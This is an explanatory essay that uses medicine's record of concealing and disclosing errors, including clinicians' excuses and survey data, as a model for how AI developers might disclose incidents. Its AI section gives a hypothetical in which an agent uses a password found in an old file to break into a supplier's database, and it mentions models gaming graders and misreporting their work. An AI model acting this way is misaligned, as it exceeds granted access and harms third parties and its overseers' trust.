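# Concealed mistakes in medicine as a model for incident disclosure by AI developers

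## What does it mean to disclose a mistake, in a hospital and in an AI company?

Disclosing a medical error means telling patients or their families that something went wrong in their care. Hospital accreditors and some US states now require it. Even so, many patients harmed by an error never learn of it, according to *Disclosure of Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Researchers have studied this silence for decades, and hospitals and governments have tried several ways to end it. AI companies now face a similar problem. Their systems can act on other people's computers and accounts, sometimes in ways nobody approved, and often only the company can say what happened. How far medicine's experience applies to AI depends partly on what counts as a mistake and who should be told.

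### Errors, adverse events and near misses

An allergic reaction to an antibiotic can show the difference between an adverse event and a medical error. If a patient with no history of allergies takes the drug and reacts to it, that is an adverse event, meaning harm caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness, but nobody has made an error. If the patient's record lists the allergy and a doctor prescribes the antibiotic without looking, the prescription is a medical error whether or not the patient is harmed. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, defines error as either failing to carry out a sound plan properly or choosing the wrong plan in the first place. The antibiotic example also comes from the Institute of Medicine.

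If the allergic patient takes the drug and, by luck, does not react, the result is a near miss, which is an error or failure that could have caused harm but did not. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, gives this example with penicillin as the drug.

Organizations use these terms less consistently than these definitions suggest. AHRQ's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) describes a nurse who hands one patient's pills to the man in the next bed, who notices and refuses them. AHRQ counts that as a near miss. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), in its *Patient Safety Definitions*, classes a refused pill as an "incident" because the mistake reached a patient, and uses "near miss" only for mistakes caught before they reach one. The difference matters when a law attaches a duty to one of these terms.

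The outcome alone rarely shows whether anyone made a mistake. A patient who dies of pneumonia caught after surgery has suffered an adverse event whether or not staff erred. If staff washed their hands badly, an error caused it, but if they did everything properly, the Institute of Medicine would attribute it to a difficult operation and recovery. Finding out requires an investigation, and even trained reviewers reading the same chart usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event occurred, as AHRQ notes. They may also disagree on whether staff could have prevented it. Their standards change too. Once researchers had shown how to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that run into a large vein), reviewers might begin to class all such infections as preventable.

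### Three audiences for bad news

News of a mistake can go to the person harmed, to an institution or regulator, and to the public. Telling the person harmed is disclosure. Telling a hospital, a regulator or a shared database, so that others can act or learn, is reporting. AHRQ's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses, treats the two as separate acts, and they require different information. Patients want to be told about every harmful error, why it happened, what staff will do to limit its effects and how the hospital will prevent another. AHRQ uses the term "full disclosure" only if there is also an apology and an acknowledgement of responsibility. A report to a safety department can leave out the apology, but it needs details such as the make of the pump and the hour of the shift.

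The National Patient Safety Foundation's *Shining a Light* (2015) distinguishes openness with patients, among clinicians, between health care organisations and towards the public. The foundation favours all four but warns that they interfere with one another. For example, clinicians who expect unfair treatment once an error becomes public may stop talking frankly to their colleagues.

Some evidence supports that worry. AHRQ recounts a survey of hospital chiefs in six US states, most of whom said that a mandatory state reporting system without confidentiality deterred staff from reporting inside the hospital. A majority also thought it encouraged lawsuits. These are the opinions of executives with an obvious interest in confidentiality, not a measured fall in reports. Still, any reporting law has to account for the possibility that a hospital may lose several internal reports for each one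 the regulator gains.

Another problem with settlements is that a patient can receive money, and perhaps a full explanation, on terms that keep later patients from learning about the mistake. William Sage of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues reviewed malpractice claims in the University of Texas System. HealthDay's *Nondisclosure Clauses Often Used in Malpractice Settlements* (2015) reports that 88.7 percent of the 124 settlements they examined contained a nondisclosure clause. Some clauses barred disclosure to regulators, a practice the institution has since dropped, according to AHRQ's *Use of nondisclosure agreements in medical malpractice settlements*. The data come from one university system, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere.

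Confidential reporting can leave out the patient. Under US rules in force since 2009, hospitals may share safety information with specialist bodies called Patient Safety Organizations, and the law shields that information from use in court. AHRQ's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019) explains that hospitals choose how much to share. This system may help a hospital fix a dangerous procedure, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the injured patient what happened.

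The Institute of Medicine concluded that reporting for accountability and reporting for learning should be separate. It proposed a mandatory system for deaths and serious harm, whose contents the public might see, and voluntary, confidential systems for the much more common lesser errors and near misses. It wanted Congress to extend legal protection to the safety data that hospitals collect to learn from, but not to information about errors that had seriously harmed someone. Anyone who claims that a remedy "increases openness" therefore needs to specify who would be able to see the information.

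### How medicine came to study its errors

Anaesthetists began working on patient safety before most other doctors. *The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology* traces this work to a 1978 study by Cooper and colleagues, after which the specialty borrowed methods from the study of accidents in other industries. According to the Institute of Medicine, deaths from anaesthesia fell from about two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the end of the 1990s.

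The largest early investigation of harm from hospital care in general grew out of a dispute over malpractice insurance. Premiums rose sharply in the mid-1980s, and nobody knew how many patients were injured by negligent care. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed the records of more than 30,000 patients discharged from 51 New York hospitals in 1984 and found adverse events in 3.7 percent of stays. Of those events, reviewers attributed 58 percent to error, and 13.6 percent ended in death. A later study of 15,000 discharges in Colorado and Utah found adverse events in 2.9 percent of stays. Of those events, 53 percent were preventable and 6.6 percent were fatal.

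These findings attracted little attention until the Institute of Medicine extended them to the whole country. Its report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Multiplying the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997 by New York's rates for adverse events, for deaths among them and for error gives the upper figure. Both figures are extrapolations from three states, not counts of deaths. The Institute of Medicine also reported the objection that they were too low, partly because the reviewers could see only the errors that somebody had written down.

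The report came out on 29 November 1999 (the printed book is dated 2000), earlier than planned, because someone had leaked it and a television network was about to run the story. Congressional hearings and a search for people to blame followed, nearly the opposite of what the committee had wanted. AHRQ's *An Overview of To Err is Human* (2008) illustrates the committee's thinking with a nurse who wheels a patient to radiology and knocks his knee against a fire extinguisher. The porter had never arrived, a new policy had cut the number of people guiding each trolley from two to one, the trolley steered badly, and the extinguisher stuck out from the wall. If a supervisor scolded the nurse and considered the matter closed, none of this would change, and the next nurse would have a reason to keep quiet.

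That argument made the 1999 report a turning point for disclosure as well as for safety. Clinicians had usually seen an error as a sign of incompetence, so they had trouble admitting one. The committee wanted them to treat it as information, though it added that people "must still be vigilant and held responsible for their actions". Care seems to have become safer since. *Could a focus on care process put care back into the US health system?* cites research that found that rates of adverse events fell between 2010 and 2019 among US patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia and major surgery. Falling rates don't show whether the patients who still suffered such events heard the truth about them.

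### How AI developers train, test and release agents

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training has two broad stages. In the first, the company runs large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. In the second, the company makes the network useful. People write or rank sample answers. The model also goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader (often automatic) scores each attempt, and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

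Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so staff learn how it behaves by running it. They may find, for example, that it has learned a shortcut because the grader rewarded it. Employees, and sometimes outside specialists, test whether the model could help someone break into a network, whether it follows its instructions and whether it misreports its own work. They run many of these tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that should keep the model's actions from affecting anything real. The tests only sample the model's behaviour, and users will put it in situations that no tester thought of.

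Companies often release a new model in steps, for example to their own staff first, then to selected customers, then to the public, through an app or through a connection that other firms build into their products. As long as the model runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can log its activity, restrict it or withdraw it. Some developers instead publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a copy, and the developer can't see what that copy does.

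An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model produces a command, ordinary software executes it, and the output goes back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. The agent's access depends on the permissions people have given it and on how well they have isolated the environment it runs in.

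Suppose a customer asks an agent to repair a payroll program. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to enter a supplier's database. The customer did not ask for that and may not notice. The supplier may never have dealt with the AI developer, and the employees whose bank details are in the database have even less connection to the developer. Something similar could happen before release if an agent under test can reach the internet through a gap in its sandbox. Unlike a patient, who knows which hospital treated her, the people an agent affects may not know that an AI system was involved.

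An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what people authorised it to do. The term is broader than "adverse event" because it includes unauthorised actions that harm nobody. If the password in the example had expired, the agent's attempt would have failed. In medicine this would count as a near miss, but it would still be an AI incident. The error in such a case is that people trained the model badly, gave it too much access or failed to monitor it.

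### Who knows first

In both fields, the party that made the mistake usually knows first and holds the records. A patient under anaesthetic cannot see the surgeon's slip, and the surgeon writes the note of the operation. The supplier in the payroll example sees at most a strange login, while the agent's instructions and commands are in logs on someone else's computers. Whoever holds the evidence can decide whether anyone else learns enough to ask about it. If medicine's record can guide AI developers, it is because of this shared position, since a frightened doctor and a large company otherwise have little in common. The company's decision to disclose passes through lawyers, security staff and executives, and any of them can give a reason to wait.

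The hospital or AI developer responsible for a mistake is not always the first to know about it. Doctors sometimes discover an error made at another hospital that neither the patient nor the original doctor knows about. *Medical error professionals' perspectives on Inter-system Medical Error Discovery (IMED)* (Miller, Vitous and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 15 American ethicists, risk managers, safety experts and lawyers about such cases. An AI developer may likewise be the last to learn of a mistake if a customer runs the agent on its own machines and keeps the logs, or if the developer has published the weights.

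The same interviews help distinguish rationalizations, which let people avoid disclosure while still thinking well of themselves, from reasons that justify silence, at least for a while. Any fair comparison depends on this distinction. When the error was clear-cut, 12 of the 15 interviewees wanted full and timely disclosure to the patient. When it was uncertain whether anyone had erred, they disagreed, and seven recommended investigating first and asking the clinician responsible. This was reasonable, since an injury often turns out to involve no error. But several also said that if the patient needed to know urgently, the doctor should speak at once, investigate afterwards and share the rest later. The sample was small, and only two interviewees had thought about the problem in depth before. Miller and colleagues concluded that uncertainty does not cancel the patient's claim to be told,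 and that where an investigation across two hospitals is hard to complete, the patient should get enough information to pursue the question directly.

An honest reason for delay justifies withholding particular facts from a particular audience for a limited time. If an AI developer's agent has broken into a supplier's database through a previously unknown security flaw, the developer has good grounds for keeping the technical details from the public until someone repairs the flaw. Those grounds do not justify hiding the break-in from the supplier, who may have to make the repair.

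## What do clinicians tell themselves when they do not disclose an error?

John Banja, a clinical ethicist at Emory University in Atlanta, studied the reasons clinicians give themselves for keeping quiet about an error and set them out in a book, *Medical Errors and Medical Narcissism* (2004). By "medical narcissism" he meant putting one's image of oneself as a competent professional ahead of the patient. In PSNet's *In Conversation with…John Banja, PhD* (2006), an interview for AHRQ's patient safety website, he acted out the conversation he thought doctors should have. He tells a Mrs. Jones that her mother should have received 10 units of insulin but got 100, and that staff believe the overdose stopped her heart. They moved her to intensive care and could not revive her. (Insulin lowers blood sugar, and a large overdose can kill.)

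To say this to Mrs. Jones, a doctor has to accept six claims: there was an error, it caused the harm, the harm mattered, the error was ours, we know enough to speak, and telling her will help. A doctor who can doubt any one of them has a reason to postpone the conversation. Banja was surprised to find that almost every case he studied contained a detail, which he called a "nugget", that could support such a doubt. The detail is often true, which makes the excuse hard to recognise, even for the person using it.

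### Denying the error or its effect

The simplest excuse Banja lists is "I don't know that this really was an error." According to Relias Media's *Avoid putting self-image, pride ahead of patient*, a trade article about his work, doctors may convince themselves that the event was a complication, or that the patient was already very sick. Mrs. Jones's doctor could truthfully tell her that low blood sugar is a known risk of insulin treatment and say nothing more.

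Some clinicians use milder words for an error. In *John Banja*, an interview he conducted with himself for a university newspaper, Banja (2005) pointed out that calling something an error is an interpretation, and that people with something to lose become ingenious at reinterpreting it, for example as an "incident". *Phenomenological study of medical interns reflecting on their experiences, of open disclosure* (Lane and Roberts, 2020) reports the same habit from interviews with 12 interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) in western Sydney about medication errors. When a patient had received too much of an opioid painkiller, one intern would tell the family that the dose was "a bit too strong" for their relative. Another described such a patient as "sleeping it off". Lane and Roberts borrow from the psychologist Jo-Ann Tsang the idea that a doctor who repeats a euphemism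 often enough comes to believe it.

Some people deny the error outright. In *Identifying self-presentation components among nursing students with unsafe clinical practice*, a clinical teacher describes a student who should have injected 3 cc of magnesium sulphate from a 10 cc vial. The patient flushed, had palpitations and said the student had used the whole vial, but the student would not accept it.

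Yet doctors can have honest doubts about whether anyone erred. Banja (2008), in *Problematic Medical Errors and Their Implications for Disclosure*, imagines a surgeon operating on a man whose abdomen is full of scar tissue from earlier operations. The surgeon works with great care but still cuts the bowel. The main US hospital accreditor then counted any unintended act as an error, so the cut qualified. But if experienced surgeons had watched and found the technique faultless, it would be misleading to tell the patient that someone had made a mistake. Banja prefers a test from the patient safety researcher Albert Wu, who asks whether skilled and knowledgeable colleagues would have judged the act wrong at the time. The insulin case is clearly an error by this test, because no competent colleague would defend giving 100 units on an order for 10.

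A doctor who has to admit an error can still question whether it caused the harm. Relias Media recounts Banja's story of an anaesthetist who switched off a patient's ventilator during surgery and forgot to switch it back on. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage from lack of oxygen. The anaesthetist said he was not convinced that lack of oxygen had caused the damage. Mrs. Jones's doctor might likewise say that her mother had a weak heart and that nobody can be certain why it stopped.

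That may be so, but the doctor is asking for more proof than medicine usually requires. Doctors choose treatments based on probable causes every day. By the same standard, they could tell a family that the overdose probably killed her, and say how sure they were. A blood sugar reading taken as she collapsed might settle the question. If nobody took one or kept the result, the hospital is using a gap in its own records as a reason not to disclose.

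### Playing down the harm

A doctor can also accept that the error did some harm but deny that the harm was, as Banja puts it, "all that bad". One of Lane and Roberts's interns gave too large a dose of heparin, which stops blood from clotting, after reading the wrong blood test. The patient had a clot in a deep vein, so the intern reasoned that thinning the blood a bit more was "probably a good thing for him". The patient was fine, but too much heparin can cause serious bleeding, and the intern was judging the decision by its lucky result.

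Nursing students reasoned similarly from past luck, recalling earlier patients who had not been harmed by the same mistake. If Mrs. Jones's mother had woken up after a glucose infusion, her doctor could have said that staff had corrected the problem and that she was unharmed. Because she died, the doctor would have to play down the death itself, perhaps by saying that it had spared her a long decline.

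Clinicians seem to feel less obliged to disclose an error when the injury is milder. In *Improving disclosure of medical error through educational program as a first step*, 79 medical students and six interns rated their duty to disclose in three cases on a six-point scale. The average was 5.75 when the error was fatal and fell to 4.83 and then 4.46 as the outcome became milder. These questionnaire answers show how people at the very start of their careers thought they should behave.

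Ethicists disagree most about the least harmful errors. In one operation Banja discusses, the surgeon closed the wound as soon as the nurses reported a correct sponge count, without waiting for the X-ray that hospital policy required. The X-ray showed a small piece of gauze inside. The surgeon reopened the wound and removed it, and the patient did well. Banja would tell the patient about the mistake, partly because the operation took longer and the second X-ray might appear on the bill. He also worries that another doctor might read the record years later and give the patient a less accurate account. The surgeon can at least explain how the hospital's own check caught the mistake.

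### Passing on the responsibility

"I don't know that this was really my fault" can be a fair thing to say, because hospital errors usually involve several people. Relias Media gives Banja's example of a surgeon who admits leaving a sponge inside a patient but adds that the nurse miscounted. In the insulin case, the doctor could point out that the written order was for 10 units. The nurse could answer that the handwriting looked like 100, and both could ask why the pharmacy didn't question the dose. Even if all of this is true, it's possible that nobody tells Mrs. Jones about the error.

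A patient in Sydney whose heart was already beating only 40 times a minute received metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, and the rate fell to 28. An intern first blamed the nurses, then called it a personal error and immediately added that with 40 patients to look after there was no time to check such things. That explanation could be useful to whoever sets the staffing levels, but it would be a poor substitute for telling the patient about the drug.

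Safety experts urge hospitals to look beyond individual blame, and this has unintentionally made shared responsibility a more respectable excuse for silence. Lane and Roberts worry that calling something a "system error" lets each person involved feel like only a small part of it. Other clinicians keep quiet to protect a colleague. "You just don't dob your colleagues in," one intern told Lane and Roberts, using the Australian term for informing on someone.

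Banja describes a Canadian and US study in which surgeons had to tell an actor playing a patient that an X-ray showed a sponge in his abdomen. In their opening explanation, 43 percent avoided the word "error", using words such as "complication" or saying nothing to suggest that anyone could have prevented it. Only half took responsibility, and some of the others blamed the nurses. Banja has some sympathy for a doctor who must explain an event that happened mostly out of sight. He suggests that the doctor admit the error on behalf of the hospital, so the family doesn't have to wait while staff work out who was to blame.

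Terry Mizrahi had described several of these defences two decades earlier. For a study published in 1984, she interviewed 74 trainee internists (specialists in adult medicine) over three years, and half said they had made serious mistakes, some fatal. She sorted their defences into denial, discounting and distancing. Trainees in denial redefined the mistake as something else. When the case was too grave for that, they discounted their own part in it and blamed the bureaucracy, their colleagues, the disease or the patient. If that failed too, they admitted guilt but distanced themselves by insisting they had done everything they could.

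Distancing is the hardest of these to spot because the doctor starts by admitting the mistake. The doctor in the insulin case might tell a colleague that the dose was wrong, add that the whole team worked for an hour to save the patient, and feel that the error had been discussed honestly. But Mizrahi was studying how trainees coped with their mistakes, and we can't tell from her categories how many of them kept the truth from a patient.

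### Waiting for more facts, or sparing the family

A doctor who accepts the error, its effect and the responsibility may still say that it is too early to talk. Investigations do turn up surprises, such as a failed infusion pump or a mislabeled vial. But the hospital could know on the first day that the order was for 10 units and that the patient received 100, even if it doesn't yet know how that happened or whether it killed the patient. Staff can tell Mrs. Jones what they know and what they don't.

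The last excuse is that telling would do no good. Banja warns doctors against assuming that a family "will not understand", and cites a survey in which 60 percent of physicians were inclined to conceal an error if they believed this. In the insulin case, the doctors might fear that Mrs. Jones would take in nothing after the word "error", or that the news would only add to her grief. An intern in Sydney kept information from a family partly because it seemed unlikely to help them decide what to do next.

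This reason can be kind, and sometimes a relative really does need a few hours before hearing more. But the person judging what the family can bear is also the person who would have to face them. In Banja's acted conversation, he avoids this problem by telling Mrs. Jones that there was an error, waiting for her response, and asking whether she would like to know what happened. She can say no or not yet, a choice she wouldn't have if she didn't know there was anything to ask about. Lane and Roberts mention related reasoning, in which a doctor defines honesty as not lying and concludes that silence is honest as long as the patient never asks.

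### "The patient was going to die anyway"

Relias Media includes the claim that the patient would have died anyway among the excuses Banja has encountered. It deserves more attention than the rest because it is often partly true. Doctors can mean at least three things by it: that the error played no part in the death, that it hastened a death that was coming soon, or that the patient was more likely than not to die, in which case the error took away a chance of survival.

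Suppose that Mrs. Jones's mother had severe heart failure and would have lived about three more weeks without the overdose. Her doctor may think of this as a small loss, but Mrs. Jones might have been planning to visit that weekend. Suppose instead that her mother had a 30 percent chance of leaving hospital alive. The doctor would be correct to say "She would probably have died anyway," but the overdose reduced that chance to zero. If a hundred patients in her condition all received a fatal overdose, about 30 of them would otherwise have gone home, and nobody could say which 30.

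Research on hospital deaths gives the excuse considerable support as a generalisation. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), experienced doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths in 34 English hospital trusts and judged that 3.6 percent were more likely than not avoidable. They also distinguished deaths to which poor care contributed from deaths that better care would have prevented, because some patients were too ill to survive that admission either way.

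Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, asked four doctors to rate each of 480 deaths at a hospital in Ottawa. The researchers used a statistical model to allow for disagreement between the doctors, and classified 31 deaths as "possibly preventable". For just five of the 31, at least half of the doctors thought the patient would probably have been alive three months later with error-free care.

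But these percentages do not apply to Mrs. Jones's mother, because both teams sampled deaths of all kinds, including those of many people who died of advanced disease after good care. A doctor who knows that a patient has just received ten times the intended dose of insulin is not dealing with an average hospital death. Kobewka and colleagues also found that the patients in their "possibly preventable" group had, on average, a notably lower predicted risk of dying in hospital than the others.

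Estimates of preventable deaths also depend heavily on the length of survival researchers ask about. *Preventability is in the Eye of the Reviewer*, a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, covered 111 deaths in hospitals for US military veterans. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), reviewers estimated that 6 percent of the patients would have left hospital alive with the best care. The estimate fell to 0.5 percent once Hayward and Hofer adjusted for variation in the ratings and counted only patients who would have lived at least three months in good cognitive health. The lower figure matters for estimating how much life a country loses to errors, but it leaves out patients who would have had ten weeks at home and those with dementia, however long they would have lived.

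Doctors who say that a patient would have died anyway are judging a course of events that never happened, and they are not very consistent at this. Kobewka and colleagues put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.14 (1 is perfect reliability). Averaging four reviewers raised it to 0.68. In the English study, pairs of reviewers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found that reviewers agreed well on whether an adverse event had occurred but only fairly well on whether anyone could have prevented it. A hospital can therefore be much more confident that something went wrong than that it made no difference to the patient's outcome.

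These reviewers had less at stake than the doctor who ordered the insulin, but they too may lean towards leniency. The share of deaths judged avoidable in the English hospitals fell from 5.2 percent in 2009 to 3.0 percent in 2012/13. Hogan and colleagues thought that a growing reluctance to criticise other clinicians might be part of the reason, along with sicker patients and possibly better care. In a reply to Hayward and Hofer, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suggested that many of their reviewers had at least an unconscious wish to show that things were not so bad, though nobody tested this. Kobewka and colleagues point out that hindsight can also have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who knows that the patient died may be too quick to blame an error. Either bias is a reason not to leave the judgement to one person, especially the person who made the mistake.

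Sometimes, though, the claim is about as true as such a claim can be. Banja describes a delirious woman in the last stage of cancer. Her family had agreed that staff should not resuscitate her but had asked them to keep giving her fluids. A nurse disconnected her drip from its pump and forgot to reset the flow meter, and so much fluid entered her body that her heart failed. She died the day after she was admitted. More than one person involved said the error might have been a "blessing in disguise".

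Banja would still tell the family. He writes that the error did not change the patient's ultimate outcome, but he also says that it hastened her death, and he doubts that heart failure is a merciful way to die. He mainly argues that hospitals promise the public care that meets professional standards, and that an error that reaches a patient breaks this promise whatever her prognosis. He adds that families feel betrayed if they find out later, although he concedes that this one might never have found out. If the family would never have found out, the argument has to rest on what the hospital owed the patient. Someone who thinks the family's peace of mind matters more could reject that argument, but they would be defending a choice to deceive the family for its own good, and the patient's prognosis doesn't settle whether that is right.

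If the claim is true, the hospital should tell the family, because it would be wrong to let them think she would have recovered without the error. The claim may also reduce what the hospital owes in compensation. But it doesn't justify hiding the fluid error, and it is irrelevant to reporting inside the hospital, because the next time a nurse forgets to reset a flow meter, the patient may be in for a minor operation. Kobewka and colleagues recommend that hospitals study faulty processes whether or not the result was severe. In the insulin case, someone needs to find out whether the handwriting, the syringe or the missing pharmacy check let the wrong dose through, regardless of the age of the woman who died.

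In *Medical Error Versus Malpractice*, Kapp recalls a 1997 episode of the television drama *ER* that shows how easily a patient's poor prognosis can become an excuse for not reporting an error. A nurse gives a patient platelets of the wrong blood type, and the patient dies. The doctor in charge tells her not to worry because the patient was "bleeding out anyway", and promises that everyone will support her if she decides not to file an incident report. She replies that they have saved patients in worse condition. The scene is fictional, but it illustrates how colleagues can supply the excuse, possibly out of kindness.

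### How strong is the evidence for self-justification?

A trainee doctor writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) remembered thinking that anyone else would have reached the same conclusion. The trainee wrote that the rationalizations "temporarily helped me feel competent". Psychologists would recognise this as a response to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The doctor in the insulin case believes "I am careful" and also knows "I gave a fatal dose". Giving up the first belief is painful, and the second can be reinterpreted.

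Banja thinks medical training makes the discomfort worse. Supervisors have traditionally expected trainees to make no errors and treated errors as moral failures, so admitting one threatens a doctor's whole professional identity. People interviewed for *Is your mind set?*, a study of medical education, similarly described doctors and students who hid their mistakes and built an image of themselves as experts who were always certain and in control.

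This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In his self-interview, Banja offered as proof the thousands of people who suspected an error, got no proper answer from their doctors and hired a lawyer. Those cases show that doctors failed to explain themselves, but not what they were thinking. Lane and Roberts asked the interns directly, but they spoke to only 12, all volunteers, and used Tsang's list of rationalizations to interpret the answers. Some interns came to see during the interview that their reasoning had been wrong, which would fit self-deception but also a wish to agree with the interviewer. Interviews after the event cannot establish whether a reason led to the silence or came later to excuse it.

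Collins, Block and colleagues (2009), in *On the prospects for a blame-free medical culture*, drew on interviews with 163 American physicians who had cared for dying patients. They found that doctors blamed themselves far more harshly than they blamed colleagues or the system. Ten years later, one still felt responsible for the death of a girl whose condition the doctor had missed. When doctors did blame the system, they did so with little feeling. One said only "It was July", the month when new trainees start work in American hospitals. If they are right, many doctors who stay silent about an error have not persuaded themselves that they are innocent.

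A doctor may take an error seriously and still make excuses for it. *Female residents experiencing medical errors in general internal medicine* quotes a doctor who never wanted to forget her error, so that she would not repeat it, but who also said that the whole team should share the blame for the patient's death. *How house officers cope with their mistakes* (Wu, Folkman and McPhee, 1993) used an anonymous questionnaire and found that trainees who accepted responsibility were more likely to improve their practice but also suffered more distress. An excuse could therefore spare even a conscientious doctor some distress. In a Tunisian survey, *North-African doctors as second victims of medical errors*, only 5 percent of doctors said that a mistake had made their practice more defensive, but its authors suspected that some had not reported behaviour that would look bad.

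Doctors can make excuses out of fear as well as vanity, and Banja himself doesn't think self-regard explains most silence. He told PSNet that the arrogant doctor who blames others by reflex is rare, and that the others keep quiet mainly because they fear lawsuits, embarrassment, or censure by colleagues or licensing boards.

Doctors may also confess to the wrong people. According to the Association for Academic Surgery, the sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months in the 1970s among trainee surgeons at the University of Chicago. In *Forgive and Remember* (1979), he divided their errors into four kinds. A technical error was a slip of skill, and a judgmental error was a bad choice of treatment. Senior surgeons forgave these if the trainee owned up quickly, dealt with the consequences and did not repeat the mistake. A quasi-normative error broke a particular senior surgeon's rules. A normative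 error was a failure of duty, such as hiding a problem from one's superiors, and surgeons found it much harder to forgive. In *Thinking Aloud*, a surgeon's commentary, Dinerstein describes normative errors as those in which people put themselves first.

Bosk's surgeons would therefore have had little patience with most of the excuses above. A trainee who ordered 100 units of insulin by mistake could expect forgiveness for reporting it at once, but not for altering the chart. Collins and colleagues, who also draw on Bosk, found that accepting blame was still the way to win colleagues' support. But the trainee confesses to other doctors, and could earn their forgiveness, learn from the mistake and feel that it was settled before anyone had spoken to Mrs. Jones.

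### Telling a sound reason from an excuse

Any of these claims can be true in a particular case and still be an excuse. To tell whether a doctor is using one as an excuse, it helps more to ask three questions about how it works in practice than to ask whether it is true.

Doctors who give a reason for not disclosing an error don't always say when they will disclose it. "We will tell the family on Thursday, when the laboratory has tested the syringe" sets a date. "We will tell them when we know more" could postpone disclosure indefinitely, because there is always more to know. A doctor who says that the patient would have died anyway doesn't plan to tell the family at all, and could give the same reason ten years later.

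It also matters whether someone else judges the reason, and who that person is. Banja suggests that hospitals quickly bring in an expert or a small group of specialists when it is unclear whether an error occurred. At one of his talks, the hospital's head of legal counsel told him that the talk contradicted everything the lawyer had learned about handling such cases. Someone whose job is to protect the hospital from claims can give useful advice, but is not well placed to decide whether Mrs. Jones should wait.

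It also helps to ask whether a clinician's reason for not disclosing an error rules out even a brief notice to the family. In a proposal that Banja describes, Bryan Liang wanted hospitals to appoint a liaison to meet the family as soon as possible, before investigators had reached any conclusion. The liaison would tell them that an investigation was under way, promise to keep them informed, invite their questions and offer further care or support. Uncertainty about the cause may justify holding back an explanation, but the hospital should still hold this meeting.

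A hospital could still evade these questions by choosing a distant date, a friendly judge, or a notice too vague to tell the family anything. The questions don't measure sincerity either, because whether a reason for waiting is sound doesn't depend on whether the doctor is frightened or sincere. In the insulin case, however, a hospital acting in good faith could answer all three on the day of the death. It could tell Mrs. Jones that her mother had received the wrong dose of insulin, that doctors from outside the team were examining whether it had killed her, and that she would hear from them by the end of the week.

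## How often do clinicians stay silent, and is it excuse or fear?

Hospitals have no count of the errors their staff never mention, so researchers have mostly asked doctors. Nearly all doctors say they would tell a patient about a serious error. Far fewer report having done so, and many of those who would speak up would avoid the word "error". Their reasons for holding back are harder to establish, because fear of a lawsuit, shame, inexperience and a convenient excuse can all lead to the same silence.

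### What doctors report having done

In the earliest of the main surveys, in May 1989, Wu, Folkman and colleagues asked 254 trainee doctors in three hospital training programmes to describe their most significant mistake of the past year (*Do house officers learn from their mistakes?*, 2003, first published in 1991). The mistake had to count as an error by Wu's test of colleagues' judgement, the trainee had to feel responsible for it, and its consequences had to be serious or potentially serious. Of the 114 trainees who described one, 31 percent reported that the patient had died. Only 24 percent had discussed the mistake with the patient or family.

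Only 5 percent of the trainees had told nobody about their mistakes. 54 percent had told the senior doctor supervising them, 88 percent had told another doctor, and 58 percent had told someone outside medicine. More than twice as many had told someone outside medicine as had told the patient or family.

Some families may have heard about the mistake from a senior doctor instead, which these figures would not count. But fewer than half of the trainees took part, and Wu and colleagues suspected that those who didn't felt more defensive and had discussed their mistakes less.

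In a larger American survey in 2009, Iezzoni and colleagues approached 500 doctors in each of seven specialties and received almost 1,900 replies, according to Science Codex's *Some physicians do not agree with, uphold standards on communication with patients*. Amednews (2012) reported that 65.9 percent completely agreed that doctors should disclose all significant errors to the patients affected. More of them, 82.8 percent, completely agreed that doctors should never tell a patient something untrue. The difference fits the reasoning in Lane and Roberts that silence is not a lie.

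Nearly 20 percent of the doctors surveyed admitted that in the previous year they had not fully disclosed an error because they feared a malpractice case, according to I.M. Matters (2012), a publication of the American College of Physicians. The survey included any doctors who had made no error that year, so the share among those with something to disclose was probably higher. The figure also excludes doctors who kept quiet only for other reasons. Brophy (2012), in *Exploring Physicians' Attitudes about and Behavior in Communicating with Patients*, objected that the survey could identify departures from professional norms but not explain them. A doctor who hides an error to avoid a lawsuit has a different ethical problem from one who hides it to spare the patient distress.

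Lauris Kaldjian of the University of Iowa and colleagues asked 538 doctors, trainees and medical students about both imaginary and real errors, in a survey described in Relias Media's *Hypothetical errors easier to 'confess' than real ones*. In the imaginary case, a doctor overlooks a patient's allergy to a group of antibiotics and prescribes one of them for pneumonia. Among the doctors and trainees, 97 percent said they would disclose the error if it caused only itching and a rash, and 93 percent said they would if it caused shock and a heart attack. But only 41 percent had ever told a patient about a real mistake that prolonged treatment or caused discomfort, and 5 percent about one that caused disability or death.

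The drop from the 93 percent of doctors who said they would disclose a hypothetical major error to the 5 percent who had disclosed a real one exaggerates the gap between what doctors say and what they do. Many had probably never disabled or killed anyone by mistake, and so had no major error to disclose. It is fairer to compare the 5 percent with the 4 percent who admitted keeping quiet about a major error; 19 percent admitted the same about a minor one. About four doctors had concealed a major error for every five who had disclosed one, though some may have done both. That is still far from the near-unanimity about the hypothetical case.

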